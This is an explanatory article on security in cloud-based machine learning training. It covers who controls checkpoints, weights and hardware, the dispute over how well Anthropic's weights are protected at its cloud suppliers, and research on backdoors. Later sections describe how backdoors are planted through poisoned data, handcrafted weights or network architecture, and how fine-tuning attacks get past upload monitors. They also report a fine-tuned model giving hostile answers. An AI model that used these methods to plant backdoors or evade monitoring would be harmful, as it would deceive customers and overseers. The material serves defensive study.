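# Security of machine learning training in the cloud and control of the training environment

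## What happens when a model is trained on someone else's computers?

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, until its outputs fit example data. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors working together for weeks. Few organisations own that many, so most rent machines from a cloud company or pay one to run the training. The security of cloud training concerns what the machines' owner, or anyone else who gets into them, could read or change during the run, and how whoever is responsible for the finished model could find out.

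The provider is the company that runs the machines or the training service. The customer specifies and pays for the training. The training environment consists of the machines, software, network connections, data stores and credentials in use while the model trains. The defender is whoever is trying to keep the model as intended and its secrets safe. This is usually the customer, and sometimes the provider, which may have a valuable model of its own to protect.

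Cost first led people to train models on rented computers. In *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud* (2020), a review of 31 papers on attacks and defences for cloud-hosted models, Qayyum, Ijaz and colleagues gave the usual reason at the time, which was that small firms and individuals could not afford graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, so they uploaded their data and model to a cloud. The customers now include some of the largest AI developers. According to the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement under which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters until May 2029. That capacity can also serve users' requests, so the money may not all be for training.

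### From upload to finished model

Suppose a hospital uses Amazon SageMaker AI, a service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, to train a model that sorts radiology reports by urgency. The hospital first copies its reports to Amazon's storage service. It then packs its training code and the software libraries the code needs into a container image, a file from which any suitable machine can start an identical copy of that software. The hospital starts the job with a single request. According to AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker Provides Training Information*, the request contains the locations of the container image and the data, along with the settings for the algorithm.

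AWS then allocates machines for the hospital, starts the container on them and connects it to the data. According to AWS's *Model training*, the service by default copies the full set of reports onto the training machines as the job starts. A streaming mode avoids this, so the disk has to hold only the finished model. Access rules, a private network and encryption keys are also available, but the hospital has to set them up.

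The job may run for hours or for months, and the hospital follows the model's accuracy and the load on the machines through AWS's monitoring tools. The training code writes the final model into a folder inside the container, and the service copies it out, as AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker AI Processes Training Output* describes. Nobody at the hospital has seen the machines that did the work, and all it has is a file of weights, plus logs and measurements that reached it through the provider.

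### A single training step

Inside the container the work is repetitive. The code takes a batch, a small group of examples (say 64 reports, each with the urgency a radiologist gave it), and runs it through the model. A loss function turns the gap between the model's answers and the right ones into one number, the loss, which is high when the answers are bad. The code then computes the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Finally the optimiser, the part of the code that changes the weights, moves each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update is

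wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

where wₜ stands for the weights at step t, gₜ for the gradient on that step's batch, and η (eta) for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the move. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient 0.2 and the learning rate 0.1, the new weight is 0.48. Then the code takes the next batch.

Large models usually train with a more elaborate rule, commonly Adam. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set each weight's step size. These averages make up the optimiser state. A stopped run needs both the weights and the optimiser state to resume on the same course.

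The formula is also a fair guide to where someone could interfere with a training run. The new weights depend on the old weights, the batch, the loss function, the learning rate, the optimiser state, and the hardware doing the calculation correctly. Changing any of these changes the model, and the resulting weights contain no record of what produced them.

Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes a service for fine-tuning openly available models. The customer writes the training loop and the loss function on an ordinary computer, specifying the arithmetic exactly, and sends instructions to the company's GPUs, which carry it out. Each part of a training step has its own instruction. One computes the gradients and another updates the weights, using Adam according to Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*. Other instructions save the state or draw sample outputs.

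### Checkpoints and restarts

Long training runs rarely finish without interruption. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of such runs, reports that when Meta trained the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, the run had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The GPUs work in step, so a single failed chip can halt the whole job. Engineers therefore have the run save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and usually of the optimiser state, and restart from the latest one. In a checkpoint of that Llama model, the weights alone take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

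Training jobs also stop for reasons other than hardware faults. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how large industrial jobs start up, includes cases where engineers roll a model back to a checkpoint where the loss was still falling and restart it several times to find a fault. Engineers also kill experiments that don't improve quickly, and sometimes they stop a job because a more urgent one needs the machines. AWS rents out cheaper "Spot" machines that it may replace in the middle of a job, and customers who use them have to turn on checkpointing.

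Checkpoints are a security risk because each one is a complete copy of the model in storage, and every restart loads one back into the run. Someone with read access to the storage can take the model before training finishes, and someone with write access could swap in different weights and wait for the next restart. In a run with about eight failures a day, like Meta's, one more interruption would attract little notice.

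### The layers beneath the job

The customer's code sits on top of a stack of equipment and software, most of which its authors never look at.

| Layer | What it is | Its part in a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | The site, power, cooling, network, processors and memory | Holds the weights in memory and does the arithmetic |
| Firmware | Low-level software built into chips and circuit boards | Starts and manages the hardware before anything else loads |
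| Hypervisor | Software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones | Keeps apart the tenants, the customers who share a provider's machines |
| Container | A package of the customer's code and its libraries, which runs apart from other programs | Carries the training code onto whichever machine runs it |
| Job scheduler | Software that assigns jobs to machines | Starts, stops, moves and restarts the job |
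| Training framework | A library such as PyTorch | Computes gradients and updates the weights across many GPUs |
| Data store | Storage reached over the network | Holds the dataset, the checkpoints and the finished model |

This order is approximate, because the scheduler and the data store usually run on separate machines, and some providers rent out whole machines without a hypervisor. The contract determines which party controls each layer.

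When a model is trained on someone else's computers, software outside the customer's code routinely monitors the training and moves the model between machines, because a run on hundreds of GPUs would otherwise never finish. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a language model on 504 GPUs. The infrastructure below the training framework sets up the software environment, allocates processors, stores checkpoints and sends alerts when something fails. To catch faults, it monitors the GPUs' memory errors, temperature and power, the status of each container, network delays and the training loss. It isolates a faulty machine, finds a replacement and restarts the session. *MoFa* describes a similar division of work. The training framework detects crashes in its own processes, while Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler, detects hardware faults and unexplained stops. After an unexplained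 stop, Kubernetes reschedules every machine in the job.

Every layer relies on the ones below it, so even flawless training code doesn't help if the machine underneath runs different code. Papernot (2018) concluded in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it.

### Four ways to get a model trained

Organisations use this stack through four main arrangements, which differ in how much of it the customer operates and what the customer ends up with.

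An organisation that trains on its **own cluster** has no provider, but it still depends on the makers of its chips and on software it downloads.

With **rented machines**, the provider supplies physical or virtual computers, and the customer installs the software and runs the training job. The model's weights are on the provider's hardware throughout the run, but the customer can inspect and copy them at any time.

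The hospital used a **managed training service**. The customer supplies the data and code, the provider chooses and operates the machines, and the customer gets back a file of weights.

With a **fine-tuning API**, the provider controls the training code as well as the computers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset, and an API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. To tune one of Google's Gemini models, a customer uploads a file of examples (Google recommends at least 100 to 500) and picks a base model, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. The customer may also set the number of passes over the data, a multiplier on the learning rate, and an "adapter size", which affects how many weights the job trains. The customer receives a model name and an endpoint, which is an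 address that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Intermediate checkpoints also come as endpoints. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the service can write its results to a folder the customer chooses only if the model is open-source, so a customer who tunes Gemini never holds the weights.

Some services don't fit neatly into one category. Google's service also offers reinforcement tuning, which trains a model on scores for its answers. The customer can supply a short Python function that does the scoring, so the training run can include some customer code. Thinking Machines runs all the GPU work, as a fine-tuning API does, but lets customers download the trained weights and use them elsewhere.

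### What security means for a training run

Information security traditionally has three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) starts from these aims in its survey of AI in the cloud, and they apply to training with little change.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data, the code and the weights. If an administrator at the provider copies the hospital's latest checkpoint, the hospital has lost confidentiality, even if the training goes perfectly.

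Integrity means that the training run performs the calculation the customer specified on the data they supplied, and returns the resulting weights. An intruder who edits the loss function halfway through the run violates its integrity.

Availability means that the run and its results are there when the customer needs them. An attacker could take them away by deleting the checkpoints. A provider's business decision can have much the same effect on a customer who doesn't hold the weights. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will work only until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

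Data is hardest to keep confidential during computation. Luqman and colleagues distinguish data at rest (in storage), in transit (on a network) and in use (in a processor or its memory). Routine encryption protects data in storage and on networks, but a processor ordinarily needs unencrypted numbers to compute a gradient, so the weights and the batch are readable in the machine's memory during training. Avoiding this requires either special hardware or cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data.

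The standard tool for checking a file's integrity is a hash function, which reduces the file to a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching fingerprint can show that the model the hospital downloaded is the one the provider stored. It can't show whether the provider or an intruder changed the training the hospital asked for. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, defines an integrity violation by its effect on behaviour, as an attack that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and in line with the attacker's. By that definition, a model can arrive exactly as the training run produced it and still be compromised if someone tampered with the training data beforehand.

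Such tampering is called data poisoning. An attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. Some poisoning reduces the model's overall performance. Other poisoning creates a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In the NIST taxonomy's example, a small square of white pixels in an image makes the model give the label the attacker wants. In the hospital's case, the trigger might be an odd phrase that makes the model mark any report containing it as routine. The model would perform as expected on every other report, so it would pass an ordinary accuracy test.

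Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor in a model, but it can have other effects, and backdoors can be planted by other means. Most backdoor research assumes that the attacker controls some of the training data and can later add the trigger to an input. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the training source code can also plant a backdoor, particularly when the customer has outsourced training to a more powerful party. An attacker can also change the weights directly, which they class as model poisoning. Their taxonomy leaves attacks on the computing platform to conventional cybersecurity, but in a cloud training run, someone who breaks into the data store by conventional means can use that access to poison the data.

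How a customer can look for a backdoor depends on what it gets back after training. If it gets the weights, it has white-box access and can examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. A customer with only an endpoint has black-box access, which means it can only send inputs and read outputs. A hospital with black-box access could test the model on thousands of real reports without ever including the trigger phrase.

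## Who controls each part of a cloud training run?

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 100 papers on data poisoning and found that the defences a defender can use depend on which of four things they have: the training data, a separate set of clean validation data, control over the training procedure, and access to the model's parameters (its weights).

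A team that trains on its own machines controls all four parts of the training run. It can remove suspicious examples before training, use a training method that limits how far a few bad examples can move the weights, and examine the finished model for damage. A team is in a much worse position if it pays someone else to do the training and can't assume they will do it honestly.

The hospital in that position still has the reports it uploaded. Cleaning them helps only if the provider trains on the cleaned reports, and Cinà and colleagues point out that the customer of a dishonest trainer never learns which dataset was used. The hospital can also ask for a particular algorithm, but the provider controls what is run. Some training methods come with mathematical guarantees against poisoned data. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced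 Training* that these methods give no protection here, because a malicious provider can choose not to use them.

If the provider hands over the weights, the customer can try detection methods that need only the model and a few correctly labelled examples. But Jia and colleagues found that a dishonest trainer could evade the most studied of these methods by adjusting an ordinary training setting.

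Of the four, only clean validation data stays entirely with the customer when training is outsourced. The hospital can keep 2,000 reports out of the upload and test the finished model on them. This test is worth running because it would catch a model with generally poor accuracy, and Cinà and colleagues conclude that a dishonest trainer could not get away with that kind of poisoning. But a backdoored model would pass the test, as would a model that an attacker had made slower without making it less accurate, an attack that Cinà and others had already proposed.

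All of this assumes the worst case, in which the provider is the attacker. A customer who rents machines from an honest provider and worries about bad examples in a public dataset still has all four.

### What each arrangement leaves to the customer

The table below compares the four arrangements, assuming that the provider is honest and its equipment works as advertised.

| What the defender may want to do | Own cluster | Rented machines | Managed training service | Fine-tuning API |
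|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the weights | At any time | At any time | From saved checkpoints, and when the job ends | Never, if the model is proprietary |
| Record internal activity | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its own code does the recording | No |
| Change the training procedure | Freely | Freely | Freely with its own code, otherwise only the settings | A few settings |
| Confirm which data the run used | From its own records | From its own records, made on the provider's hardware | From its own records, made on the provider's hardware | No, it knows only what it uploaded |
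| Keep checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it turns them on | Usually only as endpoints |
| See network logs | All traffic | Traffic on its own virtual network | Traffic on its own private network, if it sets one up | No |
| Inspect the hardware | Yes | No | No | No |

**Weights.** On rented machines, the customer can pause training at any step, copy the weights and test them. In a managed service, the customer has to wait until its code saves them. A customer who tunes a proprietary model never gets the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this customer has to trust the provider both to train the model honestly and to use that same model to answer requests.

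**Internal activity.** As a model processes an input, each layer passes a set of numbers called activations to the next. Researchers use activations to study how a model reaches its answers, and some backdoor detectors look for unusual clusters in them. Anyone who writes the training code can add a few lines to save activations, but customers who use a fine-tuning API can't add this code. Saving every activation is rarely practical. Jin and colleagues note that the volume grows with the number of layers multiplied by the number of training steps. A model with 80 layers trained for 10,000 steps would produce 800,000 sets of activations, so even a customer with full control would have to save only a sample.

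Control of the **training procedure** matters for security because some defences against poisoning change how the model trains. A customer that supplies its own container can adopt these defences, but one that uses the managed service's algorithm can change only the settings the provider exposes. A fine-tuning API exposes only a few.

**Data.** Even on its own cluster, an organisation needs records to confirm which data a run used, such as a hash of each data file and a log of the order in which the code read the examples. On rented machines the customer's code can write the same records, but on hardware that somebody else operates. The user of a fine-tuning API has a copy of the file it uploaded, but can't tell whether the provider dropped some examples, added others, or trained on the file at all. Jin and colleagues add that this is also a problem for honest providers, who can't prove that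 they did the work properly while keeping the weights secret.

**Checkpoints.** A series of checkpoints lets the customer find out when a model changed. In the scheme of Jia and colleagues, the customer downloads the weights after every *k* steps. With *k* = 1,000, a run of 100,000 steps would give 100 checkpoints. For a model the size of the largest Llama 3, at 810 gigabytes a copy, these would take up 81 terabytes, so a customer with a large model would probably keep fewer. If checkpoints are available only as endpoints, the customer can query each version but can't compare the weights.

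**Network logs** show which machines exchanged data with the training run, and how much. A customer on rented machines can log what enters and leaves its own virtual network, but doesn't see the management network that the provider uses to start, monitor and replace machines. If someone at the provider copied a checkpoint directly from the storage system, the evidence would be in the provider's logs.

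**Hardware.** Only an organisation with its own cluster can open a server and check whether anyone has added a device or replaced a chip, and even that organisation has to trust the company that made the chips. Renting a whole physical machine doesn't give the customer a right to enter the building. Some processors can send a remote customer a signed statement about the software they are running, which partly makes up for the lack of physical access.

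If the provider is dishonest, many entries in the two middle columns are weaker than they look, because the customer's own records come from machines the provider controls.

### Being able and being allowed

Being able to do something to a training run is different from having the right to do it. An administrator at a cloud company may be able to read a customer's weights from memory without having any right to see them. A customer who paid for a fine-tuned model may have the sole right to use it but no right to see its weights.

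Contracts deal mainly with rights. AWS's standard customer agreement allows the company to access or use customers' content only as needed to run the service or comply with the law. Its service terms go further for machines built on Nitro, AWS's system for dividing up and isolating servers, and state that AWS staff have no technical means of reading customers' content on those machines. Outsiders can test that engineering claim to some extent. The standard agreement is a promise about how employees will behave, and a customer who suspects a breach would have to prove it, probably with logs that AWS holds.

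Both are about the customer's "content", a word that fits a model less neatly than a folder of hospital reports. Luqman and colleagues compared the privacy guarantees of major cloud providers, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and concluded that those covering models rest on definitions written for data. This may make little practical difference on rented machines, where the model is plainly the customer's file because the customer put it there. Fine-tuning is harder to classify, because the hospital's examples might train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is useless without the provider's base model. The hospital might own what the adapter learned from its reports, but it could not use the adapter anywhere else. Luqman and colleagues propose sorting models and data by who owns them and who may use them, which at least makes such cases visible.

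Whether an act counts as a security incident also depends on the distinction between ability and authority. In a June 2026 proposal for AI legislation, Anthropic recommended that the law treat it as a critical safety incident when someone copies out a developer's weights without authorisation, or deliberately and maliciously alters them without authorisation. By that definition, an engineer who clones a failing disk that holds a checkpoint has done nothing wrong. If the same engineer makes a second clone to take home, that is a critical incident, though the two commands may look identical in a log. To detect theft, a customer therefore needs to know what the provider's staff had permission to do as well as what they did.

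### When the provider is the defender

The provider of a fine-tuning API keeps the weights because it has to protect its model, including from customers. It also has to worry about what customers upload, because their examples change a model that the provider will keep running on its own machines under its own name.

A customer might upload harmful material to undo a model's safety training, so that it answers requests it used to refuse. Providers can screen uploads, but 2025 research suggests that screening is not enough. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the tuned model gave hostile or dangerous answers about a fifth of the time. The training file contained no hostile remarks for a filter to find, and a customer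 with a lot of careless code could conceivably do something similar by accident.

Davies, Winsor and colleagues studied deliberate misuse in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*. They built training sets of individually harmless examples and used them to get harmful information out of models tuned through OpenAI's service. A monitor that judged examples one at a time missed these attacks, though it had caught others. A provider can respond by examining each dataset as a whole or by testing the tuned model before the customer can use it, but both are more complicated than filtering uploads.

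These defences reduce honest customers' privacy. A provider can't screen the hospital's radiology reports without reading them, at least by machine, and the more thoroughly it looks for hidden patterns, the more of the data it has to process. So the provider has a legitimate reason for the kind of access that a hospital would like to rule out. Jin and colleagues designed their auditing method for customers, who have reasons to distrust the provider's training, and it would not stop a customer from uploading harmful examples.

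### Whose machines the leading laboratories use

The largest AI developers are in a stronger position than a hospital because they write their own training code and can negotiate their own contracts, but several still depend on machines that competitors own. Anthropic's arrangements are unusually well documented because it published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers. Between May and October, Anthropic also made a series of deals with SpaceX totalling $120.5 billion of capacity through 2029. It has built software that distributes its work over four families of chips at these companies, partly to avoid depending on any one of them.

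Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, but they are also its suppliers, its investors and customers for its models. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that they could put their own computing needs first, and that they could "gain insight" into its business and its need for computing power and use this in their own strategies. They would not have to read any weights to do so, because a cloud company knows how many machines a customer has reserved and for how long. A sudden order for tens of thousands of chips suggests that a large training run is about to start.

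Anthropic now plans to meet a growing share of its needs through its Anthropic Direct programme, with rent of $125.2 billion over five-year leases. Forlini describes this as essentially Anthropic setting up its own data centres. The arrangement still differs substantially from the one in the first column of the table, because outside partners will provide the buildings and power, manage the sites and lease the computing capacity to Anthropic. The change removes a competitor from the arrangement, but another company's staff will still work on site.

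SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models and competes directly with Anthropic. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic all the capacity at its Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, while xAI kept working at Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). But a passage from SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, includes capacity at both sites in Anthropic's agreements, so the two rivals seem to share at least one of them. Accounts also differ on how Anthropic uses Colossus 1. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) lists both training and serving users as purposes, while Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic was using the site only to serve users because its mix of chips was poorly suited to training.

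A supplier also has control over how long compute stays available. According to the same passage in SpaceX's prospectus, either party can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. That would be enough time to finish many training runs or move the checkpoints elsewhere, but very little time to find another 220,000 GPUs. Willison recorded that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also wrote publicly that the company reserved the right to "reclaim the compute", depending on how a customer's AI behaved.

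Other laboratories fall elsewhere in the table. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres, so it does not rely on an outside cloud provider. OpenAI relied for years on Microsoft's cloud, and in November 2025 it also agreed to buy $38 billion of capacity from AWS over seven years.

### Do security promises cover the supplier?

Several AI companies have published frameworks for controlling dangerous models. Anthropic's, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a security standard called ASL-3 for models that could seriously help someone trying to build chemical or biological weapons. One of the standard's main purposes is to protect the model's weights from theft, according to the report Anthropic published when it brought the standard into force in May 2025.

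Anthropic described its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, and they are still on its page of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Employees would get only temporary access to model weights, and to get it they would have to give a reason, confirm it with a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. The company also planned to audit its cloud settings regularly and to use fake model weights as bait for intruders. Most of these measures control what Anthropic's own people and software can do. They would make it much harder for an employee to steal a model, but would give rather less protection against someone who runs the underlying machine.

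Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists the attackers that ASL-3 should withstand, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams" and internal employees. It excludes both state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with comparable resources. A footnote also excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as those who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Until Anthropic widened this insider exclusion on 14 May 2025, it covered only highly sophisticated insiders working under state control.

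In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy, in which it had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at its suppliers. Customers could use Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds in many parts of the world, and Microsoft had just joined them, so copies of the weights had to be in a large number of ordinary data centres. Habryka wrote that if a senior executive at one of those companies ordered it, a corporate espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights, and a competent team could then extract them.

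Habryka was writing about machines that answer users' requests, but the argument also applies to training. Although a training run uses fewer sites, the weights are still in the memory of the supplier's machines, along with the optimiser state.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including clouds, and that he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the May footnote put the threat outside the policy's scope. He counted anyone with authorised access as an "insider", including people at a supplier. He also doubted that executives at these companies would approve such a theft, at least with AI at anything like its current level. He thought the main worry at this stage was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

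Much of the exchange that followed was about the word "insider". Habryka said everyone he had asked took it to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that this reading would exclude 50 to 100 people from the promise, whereas Karnofsky's seemed to exclude 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky answered that he didn't think thousands of people at suppliers had authorised access to weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote covers access to *systems that process* weights, which a data-centre manager has even without authorisation to see the weights. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves and didn't know why the footnote was worded differently.

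That reply weakened Anthropic's argument from the wording of the promise. If the exclusion covers only people with authorised access to weights, the promise still applies to a supplier's executive without that authorisation, and Anthropic has to be able to keep that person out. Karnofsky guessed that it would be quite hard for such people to get the weights, though he said he wasn't personally confident.

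The disagreement came down to whether physical access to a machine gives access to the data on it, and the participants had little evidence they could show. One commenter objected that Habryka was confusing physical closeness to a machine with access to what is on it. The commenter cited AWS's Nitro system, which has no administrator account that can read customers' data, and a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have long been able to defeat such protections. He cited an Anthropic paper on the measures data centres would need to withstand physical attack, most of which were not yet standard practice. The NCC review supports the claim that an AWS employee can't log in and read a customer's memory, but it is weaker evidence that AWS could keep out the team Habryka had described, which would have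 tools, time and an executive's protection.

The entrepreneur Max Hodak called it absurd to think a large cloud company would attempt the theft, since it would probably be a felony and the damage to a company like Microsoft would far outweigh any gain. Habryka answered that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests with less to gain. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three suppliers had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He objected that a promise should mean what it appears to mean, though he did not think Anthropic had been reckless to use these clouds.

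Habryka had the stronger argument about the policy's wording. The policy lists "internal employees" among its attackers, so a reader who then sees the word "insider" will naturally think of them. But whether Anthropic broke the policy depends on protections at its suppliers that Anthropic would not describe and Habryka could not examine.

Karnofsky said in the discussion that he would push for clearer wording, and that including so much specific detail in the policy was probably a mistake. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole document with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which moves detailed goals into a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap and provides for regular Risk Reports. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the roadmap's aims for security and other areas are now "public goals" and no longer commitments. The public version of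 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is redacted, partly to avoid telling attackers about current protections. Only full-time employees, the board and the trust that oversees the company receive the complete text. There may be good reasons for restricting access, but it would make an argument like Habryka's harder to have today.

### The state

Governments can also control a training run, usually without operating any of the machines. One way is through the provider. AWS's customer agreement makes an exception for complying with the law, so a binding order can permit AWS's staff to access content they would otherwise have no right to touch. The order doesn't by itself make access technically possible, and a provider that has blocked its own access to customers' memory may have nothing readable to hand over.

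A government can also decide who may train at all. In the United States, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Earlier export controls had concentrated on where the chips went, so Chinese laboratories could get around them by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The new rule closes much of that route by requiring a licence to supply chips to these data centres, so a company in a third country may need American permission because of who its customers are. To know whether it needs a licence, the company has to know who is renting its machines and how much they use, which gives it a reason to watch its customers more closely.

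In such a case, the customer can lose its training environment without any attack, even if the provider wants to keep the customer. *The Business Times* reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost overseas access entirely.

The US government has also used this power against an American developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July, according to an October article in *Lawfare*. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, described the government's ability to shut the company down as a risk for investors. Anthropic is also in court over the Department of War's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk after it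 refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the company's prospectus. A government that nationalised a laboratory would gain authority over both its weights and its training code, and the laboratory's cloud contracts would offer no protection against the new owner.

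## What could a dishonest provider do to the model?

An attacker who can change only the training data has limited influence over the model. Suppose someone slips 50 false reports into the hospital's dataset before the upload. Those reports affect the model only through the gradients that the training code computes from them, and the attacker did not write that code. The hospital can also search for the false reports because they are in its own files.

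A provider that runs the training can change the data and every other part of a training step, as well as the random numbers the run starts from and the finished weights. It is harder to defend against than an attacker who can only change the data, because it can skip any defences built into the training. The hospital may also find nothing suspicious in its own files, because the provider can poison a separate copy of the data or edit the weights instead. A provider that knows how customers usually test their models can build several versions, run the tests itself and deliver one that passes.

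### BadNets

The idea that an outside trainer might plant a backdoor in a neural network goes back to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. In their scenario, a customer sends a trainer data and a description of the network, including the number and size of its layers, and the trainer sends back the weights. The customer doesn't fully trust the trainer, so it measures the model's accuracy on examples it has kept back and accepts the model only if the accuracy reaches a target. A dishonest trainer never sees those examples and has to keep to the customer's network design, but it can otherwise do what it likes, including setting the weights by hand.

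In their experiments, Gu and colleagues mostly used data poisoning. They began with a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy and trained versions of it that misread any digit with a single bright pixel in the corner of the image. On ordinary digits, the error rate never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points.

The researchers then turned to a system that finds American traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They copied some training images, pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They did this with three different pictures and trained a separate model for each.

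| Model | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the sticker that it read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 90.0% | Not measured |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

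Accuracy on the customer's test set didn't reveal the backdoor because none of the test images had a sticker. A bigger test set wouldn't help much. If the hospital's trigger phrase turns up naturally in one report in a million, a test on 2,000 reports has about a 0.2% chance of including it at least once. Even then, the hospital would see only one more wrong answer, which would look like an ordinary mistake.

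The averages hide some damage. The model with the bomb trigger classified only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs correctly, compared with 88.3% for the honestly trained model. Gu and colleagues could see this drop only because they had trained both models. A customer who has outsourced the training has no honestly trained model for comparison and has to set an accuracy target some other way, for instance from a simpler model trained in-house, which will often give a lower target.

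A backdoor can survive further training by the customer. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last few layers on Swedish ones. The result was slightly more accurate on ordinary Swedish signs than one retrained from a clean model (74.9% against 72.7%), but its accuracy fell to 61.6% when the trigger was present. Certain neurons in the backdoored model responded only to the trigger. When the researchers multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy with the trigger fell to 45.1%, though accuracy on ordinary signs also dropped, to 68.3%.

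### Backdoors without poisoned data

An attacker can also build the whole backdoor by editing weights, as Hong, Carlini and Kurakin showed in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Many neurons in a trained image classifier contribute little to its answers. Hong and colleagues found them by switching neurons off one at a time to see whether accuracy fell, which required only about 100 sample images. They changed the weights leading into some spare neurons so that they responded strongly to the trigger and very little to anything else. Then they strengthened the connections from those neurons to the answer they wanted. On four image datasets, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time, and the models lost about three percentage points of accuracy.

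A provider could do this after the training job ends and before delivering the model. The data, training code and loss record would all be genuine, so a customer who audited them all would find nothing wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether such a backdoor survives fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues designed theirs to survive by keeping the altered neurons nearly inactive on ordinary inputs, so that further training would barely change their weights. But in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a handcrafted model on a new set of traffic signs, and the backdoor disappeared after a single pass through the data. They were testing a rival method against their own and used different networks, so a determined attacker might do better. Fine-tuning a delivered model on trusted machines is worth trying, but a customer can't rely on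 it to remove a backdoor.

The researchers' own method hides the backdoor in the **architecture**, the arrangement of a network's layers and the connections between them. They took a standard image classifier and added a connection from the original image to one of the later layers. There, a fixed calculation checks for a tiny checkerboard of black and white pixels. If the checkerboard is present, the calculation adds very large numbers to the layer's output, which outweigh everything else the network has computed. On a common set of small photographs, the model was right 80.2% of the time without the checkerboard and 10.0% with it, the same as guessing among ten classes.

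The calculation that detects the checkerboard has no trained weights, so training can't overwrite it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues erased all the weights and retrained the network to recognise celebrities. This removed the backdoors made by poisoning and by handcrafting, but the architectural backdoor survived, and the checkerboard made the model identify every face as Will Smith.

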